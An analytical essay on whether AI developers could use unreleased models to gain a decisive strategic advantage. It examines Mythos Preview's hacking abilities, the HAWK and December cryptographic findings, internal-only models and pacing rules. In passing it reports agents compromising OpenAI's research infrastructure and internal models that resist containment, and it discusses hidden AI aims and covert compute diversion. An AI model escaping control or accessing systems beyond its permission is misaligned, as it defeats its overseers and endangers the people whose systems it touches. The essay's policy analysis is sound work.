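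Reuters cited an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. It also cited two people familiar with Chinese developers who called distillation one factor among several. If the official is right, a leader could recover much of its lead by ending sales to the public or learning to detect bulk copying. But if distillation is only one factor, ending sales would mean giving up the leader's income for a much smaller gain.

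In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from China and were several months behind the strongest models on public sale. Unlike a customer, someone who has downloaded a model no longer depends on the developer for access, and the developer cannot see their questions. A lag of several months is long for this market, but it would be too short for most of the slower routes to power, since the Omegas needed two years to build better hardware.

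In Bostrom's worked example, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. If distillation saved the rival four months, the rival would reach the crossover a month before the leader reached strong superintelligence.

People carry knowledge between companies as well. The original announcement of GPT-2 had seven authors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, as the company's chief executive and president. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and later started a competitor too. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If one in twenty left in a year, about 265 people would take some knowledge of its work elsewhere. Most would know only a small part, but knowing which approaches failed can save a rival months.

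A project would lose staff whether it stayed secret or sold AI to the public, but commercial success makes it easier for those who leave to find investors for their own companies.

### Customers want systems that act

Like a confined oracle, which only answers questions, OpenAI's 2020 interface took in text and returned text. But OpenAI invited customers to build it into their own products. A customer could write a program that sent each answer straight to a website, a database or another computer without anyone reading it first.

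OpenAI knew about this risk and listed ways to make such products safer, including a human check on the output, limits on length and subject, and active monitoring. These are weaker versions of the restrictions Bostrom proposed for oracles. A seller can require them, but they make its product less convenient, and customers can compare it with products that have fewer restrictions.

Suppose a software task takes a hundred steps and a person needs two minutes to read and carry out each of the model's answers. The task then takes more than three hours of human work, however fast the model is. If the model can edit the files and run the tests itself, a person might spend ten minutes checking the result. Most customers will pay more for the second arrangement, so companies have given their models access to web browsers, code and files. The models now act as agents that work on a task for hours,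 which makes them genies in Bostrom's terms.

A seller that gives up confinement risks incidents like the unauthorised access that Anthropic disclosed to its investors. An oracle with no internet connection could not have entered anyone's system by itself. A developer could still keep a confined model for private use, but it would have to run that model differently from the products its staff and customers use every day, and would lose the speed that makes those products valuable.

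### Five points and eight days

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, the group reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored a record 174. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead of five points represents

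5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36 years,

or a little over four months of progress at the usual rate.

On 17 November Epoch reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's newer model roughly tied Fable 5.2, so an apparent four-month lead had disappeared within eight days.

OpenAI must have been developing its model long before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, rather than doing four months of research in those eight days. The two projects were probably close together all along. The four-month figure compares a new model with an older one, so it reflects the timing of releases more than the distance between the companies. The eight-day gap is also an imprecise measure of that distance, because a company chooses when to release a model and may hold it back for testing.

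The lead in sales has also been unstable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when its revenue grew by "only" 45 per cent and several of its models disappointed customers. Some weeks later Anthropic held the record on Epoch's index, and then shared it.

Such an index cannot show whether either company has a decisive strategic advantage, because it combines many abilities into one number. Two models can tie overall but differ greatly in the ability that matters. For example, if the index were a simple average of ten tests, a model could score ninety points higher than its rival on a hacking test and ten points lower on each of the other nine, and the two would have the same average.

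A point on the scale also doesn't represent a fixed amount of power. Five more points might mean slightly better prose, or might be just enough for a model to automate a bottleneck in AI research. The index covers only models that Epoch can test, and developers have stronger ones that they have not released. It is good evidence that no company has had a long lead in the models it sells, but a company could still have a long lead in unreleased models.

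### Drexler's forecast of many services

Drexler (2019), an engineer at Bostrom's own institute, questioned the idea of a single superintelligent machine in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposed looking at what developers actually make, which is systems that provide services to people, such as translating text, designing a bridge or writing a program. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI services could speed up the development of further services. Progress might then accelerate across many tools and the people who use them, without any one machine rewriting itself in private.

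He called the end point "comprehensive AI services". Together the services could do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services on request. Agents would be one type of product among many. If someone eventually built a dangerous self-improving agent, the world would already have superintelligent abilities. A private oracle would have the same problem, because its owners' opponents could buy advice of similar quality.

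Drexler was also more hopeful about oracles than Bostrom was. He thought developers could optimise advice for its results without optimising it to persuade. For example, they could score a financial adviser on how well clients do if they follow its advice, and ignore how many follow it, so the adviser would gain nothing by being persuasive. But he warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways. This is a disadvantage of selling answers, since a company that depends on customers has a reason to please them.

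Drexler's forecast fits the market well. Several companies sell AI as a service, people use it for a very wide range of tasks, and the acceleration in AI research that OpenAI has measured comes from many agents working on tasks that people choose. The forecast fits the technology less well. Drexler thought developers would best achieve broad abilities by combining many narrow components, but they mostly train one general model and use it for nearly everything. He also argued that highly general agents would offer no compelling value over services. Customers now pay a great deal for agents, although most of these agents have limited tasks and would count as services in his sense.

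A handful of companies each own a general model that can answer almost any question, and each can use it before, or instead of, selling it. If these abilities were spread over thousands of services from different suppliers, nobody would own anything like an oracle.

### Sales as a source of the lead

The strongest objection to the argument so far is that a project might get its lead by selling AI. OpenAI argued in an early mission statement that by being at the forefront it could influence the conditions under which human-level AI appeared. A project needs computers to stay at the forefront, and customers now pay for them. Christiano had similarly argued against hoarding AI, because a company that sells it can outgrow one that does not.

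Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, which he calls "closing the loop", and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If he is right, the products pay for an attempt to reach the crossover.

He also reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The share sale and the private placement would add about $105 billion, for a total of $236 billion. That is about a quarter of its $900 billion in commitments, so it needs customers in the long run. But it is more than three times the $70 billion due in the next 12 months. A company in this position could stop selling for several months and use all its computers privately without running out of money, which might be long enough for a plan that depends on a short decisive period.

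The money from selling AI to the public would allow a company to withdraw it from sale later, though this doesn't mean any company intends to. But millions of customers would notice a sudden withdrawal on the first day, and it would alarm rivals and governments much as the disappearance of papers on nuclear fission alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov in 1942.

Shareholders might also object, but they may have little power to act. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic designed this structure to give its public mission weight against profit, but it also allows outsiders to finance a leading project without being able to direct it.

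A project would do better to keep selling and use some of its computing power privately. Bostrom foresaw that an ordinary software business could serve as a front. A real AI company is far better cover than the shell companies in Tegmark's story because it has a legitimate reason to buy chips, hire researchers and use as much electricity as a city.

The accounts would not reveal a diversion of computing either. A tenth of Anthropic's computing in the second quarter of 2026 cost about $560 million. Its total computing bill grew by about $2.3 billion between the first quarter and the second, so an outsider could easily mistake a $560 million diversion for ordinary growth. Engineers inside the company would be more likely to notice, and suppliers might notice if the pattern of use changed.

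So a company can sell AI to a billion people and still ask its own questions in secret. But if it asks the same model its customers use, its rivals can buy the same answers. Secrecy is therefore useful only if the company has kept a better model for itself.

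## What advantage unreleased models still give

Every new model is private for a while, because its developer tests it before selling it. During that time, the developer's staff can ask it questions and customers can't. In 2026, developers kept some models private for longer and gave others only to chosen partners, mainly because they feared the public might misuse them.

An unreleased model puts its owner ahead of the public, but not necessarily ahead of its rivals. Suppose two companies are two weeks apart and each keeps its newest model private for six months. The leader's best model is then six months ahead of anything on sale, but only two weeks ahead of its rival's private model. A six-month lead might be enough to outwit an ordinary company or a small state, but a leader that wanted to stop the rival project would have only a two-week lead over it.

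### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company did not offer it to the public. Instead it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners, and reported that roughly 40 more organisations responsible for critical software had access. The organisations were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use.

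Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the search had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, faster than the partners could check, disclose and repair them. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

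A project following the oracle plan would have kept the flaws to itself. Ten thousand unreported flaws in widely used software would give it a powerful means of attack, and each report to a software maker leaves it with one fewer. Anthropic also gave the model to Google, which competes with it to build more powerful AI. The unreported flaws would have lost value anyway as other people found them. If others found and repaired a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, about 2,800 would be left after a year.

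### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. For example, an attacker might find a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt a computer's memory, then work out the exact input that turns the corrupted memory into control of the machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at the two abilities separately and found a clear advance only in exploiting flaws.

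Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its lead over a rival is smaller if the rival is also ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. That suggests a gap of roughly four months between the two models, although the intervals overlap.

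Anthropic probably did have a real lead in exploitation for some months, although some evidence suggested no gap. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests in which GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised version, matched Mythos Preview at both finding and exploiting flaws. According to Epoch, people thought the ordinary GPT-5.5 had caught up because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer and harder tests showed a large difference.

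A lead of a few months can decide whether an all-or-nothing task succeeds. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests AI models on simulated networks that they have to break into step by step. On one of these networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute judged the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly. But a simulation is only a rough guide to a rival's real network, where staff may notice an intruder and stop the attack.

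The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

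If spending more on longer searches can make up for a weaker model, a rival whose model is slightly weaker could find many of the flaws the leader finds. A private model would then help its owner less in collecting flaws than in using them.

Restricted access has since spread to OpenAI. In September Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Such restrictions keep dangerous abilities from the general public but are a poor way to keep a strategic secret, since by June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview or were about to get it.

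### The published attack on HAWK

In July Anthropic published a result that a secret project might have kept to itself. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK is meant to resist quantum computers, future machines that could break many of today's codes. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

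Halving a key's strength cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. If breaking a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a key of half the strength takes 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Mythos Preview found the attack with one researcher's help for about $100,000. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The designers of HAWK withdrew it the next day.

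Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack gave Anthropic no immediate power. A developer in that position could have kept the attack secret, waited for HAWK to become a standard, and then forged signatures on software updates or contracts. But adoption would have taken years, and someone else with a similar model might have found the attack in the meantime.

Publication also let outsiders confirm the result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that an attack like this is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. If the finder keeps an attack secret, outsiders have to rely on the finder's claim that it works.

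### The weaknesses announced in December

The real event that most resembles an oracle giving its owner a strategic secret became public in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer methods. The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

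Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but they do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

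Neither company named the algorithms, so outsiders began to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several of these guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA wanted people to replace. He inferred that the attack might need no quantum computer and might affect elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one common curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

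A secret method for breaking a code suits the plan better than a new battery or drug would, because it is text, needs no factory, and is most valuable when nobody else knows about it. Someone who has it and can intercept the messages can read them without alerting the sender. They can also read messages they recorded earlier, even if the sender has since replaced the weak code. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

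But AI companies, unlike intelligence agencies, do not have large stores of intercepted messages. By reporting the weaknesses they found, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore gave the US government a secret that it was far better placed to exploit, although there is no public evidence that it has done so.

Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news, according to Bloomingbit, so a company that knew beforehand could have profited more simply by betting on the fall. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

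### Two finders and a public warning

The plan depends on only one project having the answer. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so neither could count on being the only one to know. Others may find them too. If five more groups have good enough models, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding the weaknesses in any month, the chance that none succeeds within six months is only about 21 per cent. British government cryptographers kept their discoveries secret for decades, but academics made the same discoveries within a few years.

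The warning helps other groups that are searching, because they now know that there is something to find, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed governments that an atomic bomb would work. If Valsorda's method of reading the NSA's guidance is sound, these groups also know roughly where to look. The companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States also do such research, but they could not get the whole world to replace its cryptography without giving a reason.

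Both companies are moving the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Others will take longer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. A group that finds the method this winter could therefore have years to use it against slower organisations.

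Knowledge of the discovery has also spread beyond the two companies. The British agency learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and the head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, said that his firm had been briefed. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Evidently, a private company can share a strategic secret with governments and selected firms without the method leaking at once. But outsiders were naming likely targets within two days of the first announcement, so at least one fact had leaked or could be inferred.

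Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had been exploiting them. If so, the AI models only rediscovered what a state already knew. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, gave evidence against this when he told reporters that the discovery was new. But his agency is part of GCHQ, which also breaks codes and would be unlikely to reveal that the weaknesses were already known.

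By withholding the dates, the companies also conceal how long they had the secret before the first public warning, which might have been weeks or months. During that time the companies, the US government and anyone else they told had an advantage over everyone still relying on the weak methods.

### Keeping the best models inside

In November 2026, a debate about whether developers should release their strongest models became public. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their best internal models could be safely released. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while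 others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The employees know these models better than any outsider, but "far more powerful" is not a measurement. The report is good evidence that both companies have more powerful models than the public has, but much weaker evidence about how long that lead is or which company is ahead.

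Keeping a model internal for safety would recreate one of the plan's main conditions. It could also lengthen a lead, because the private model would help to build its successor. Suppose a leader's private model makes its research 1.5 times as fast, while a rival has only a weaker model that makes its research 1.25 times as fast. In a year the leader makes 18 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes 15, so the gap grows by three months. If the rival has an equally good private model, the gap does not grow. OpenAI's measurements of its agents' work do not show the actual speedup for either company.

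Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from training their own systems on its answers. The owner can still train on those answers, and could use them to build a weaker model to sell. The company would then earn income from customers while rivals could copy only the weaker model.

Some of the advantage would be political. Davidson and colleagues saw exclusive access to strategic advice as a danger even in a democracy. Under an internal-only policy, nobody outside the company could ask for the same advice without its permission.

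### Anthropic's two-week wait

In September, the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November, proposing principles for legislation and announcing voluntary measures by Anthropic.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

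The wait and the training delay reduce Anthropic's private lead by slowing its internal progress. The pause on releases widens that lead, because the public doesn't get access to whatever Anthropic builds in the meantime.

How much a wait matters depends on how quickly one model follows another. If a company needs *g* days to build the next model with the newest one's help, a wait of *w* days lengthens the cycle to *g* + *w*. The pace of progress then falls by

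*w*/(*g* + *w*).

| Time to build the next model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% slower | 33% slower | 43% slower |
| 14 days | 50% slower | 81% slower | 87% slower |

If a project needed ten generations of models to get from the crossover to strong superintelligence, a 14-day wait before each would add up to 140 days, a 60-day wait to about 20 months, and a 90-day wait to about two and a half years. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. They still show why a fixed wait has its greatest effect in a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the proposed wait a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement ("RSI"), in which AI builds better AI with ever less human help.

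In Bostrom's scenario, the leading project could win because the last stretch of development was short compared with its lead. A legally required wait for every project would lengthen that stretch and make a decisive advantage much less likely. A voluntary wait delays only the company that adopts it, so waiting 14 days would use up a two-week lead.

The six-week delay in training may have little effect on the world. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue. The delay could affect Anthropic's position much more, because rivals can use the full six weeks.

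Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the US lead over China is far shorter. He therefore wants a pause and an international agreement. If he is right about the time needed, no company has a long enough lead to make superintelligence safe, even if it hides its best model.

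### How internal models differ from confined oracles

An AI that speeds up research needs more freedom than the early writers expected, since they thought the leading project would confine its most capable machine most tightly. It edits programs, starts experiments, and works on the same computers that its developers use to train the next model, which makes it a genie acting on the company's own systems. The July incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure supports Anthropic's claim that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

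A confined oracle could supply some of the same advantages. It could have found the attack on HAWK, since people can check and use a mathematical attack without connecting the machine to anything. But it could not run thousands of experiments by itself, so it would extend its owner's lead much less. A company could keep its best model confined if it wanted only secrets, but would have to lift the confinement, at least within the company, if it wanted the model to speed up its research.

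Tegmark's Omega Team was small enough to keep a secret, but AI companies want large numbers of researchers and engineers to use their newest models, which makes it harder to hide a model's existence or general ability. The companies can more easily hide a particular answer, as they have done with their cryptographic methods.

The model may also refuse some requests from staff. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards on their internal models as well as their commercial ones, to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The operators can remove these safeguards, just as they can remove the rule that an oracle should decline disruptive questions.

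### Rules for models that nobody can buy

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that governments pay too little attention to what companies do with a model before they release it. It warned that an AI with hidden aims could influence the design of its successors while automating research, and that a company could use automated research to gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. The report proposed that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, control which people and systems can use a model, and share information about it with selected outsiders, including governments.

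California has since adopted a version of some of these ideas in SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of any assessments of these internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

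The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers, for example, help with weapons of mass destruction and models that escape their developer's control. It would usually not cover a company asking its own model how to outmanoeuvre a competitor or win over a government. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a leading developer.

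Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The code helps them comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties mainly apply to models put on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, but according to its preamble, the riskiest models should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that the company has used internally for years and never sold.

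Neither set of rules forbids a company from keeping a more powerful model than the ones it sells, or requires it to tell the public what it has learned from that model. Reports are also due only every three months, and a company could gain and lose a two-week lead several times between them.

Mowshowitz's commentary lists embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", meaning outside experts who work inside the company, as one of Amodei's proposed principles. These evaluators could learn about a powerful private model within days. To discover whether its owners were using it to gain power, they would also need to see the questions that senior executives had asked it.
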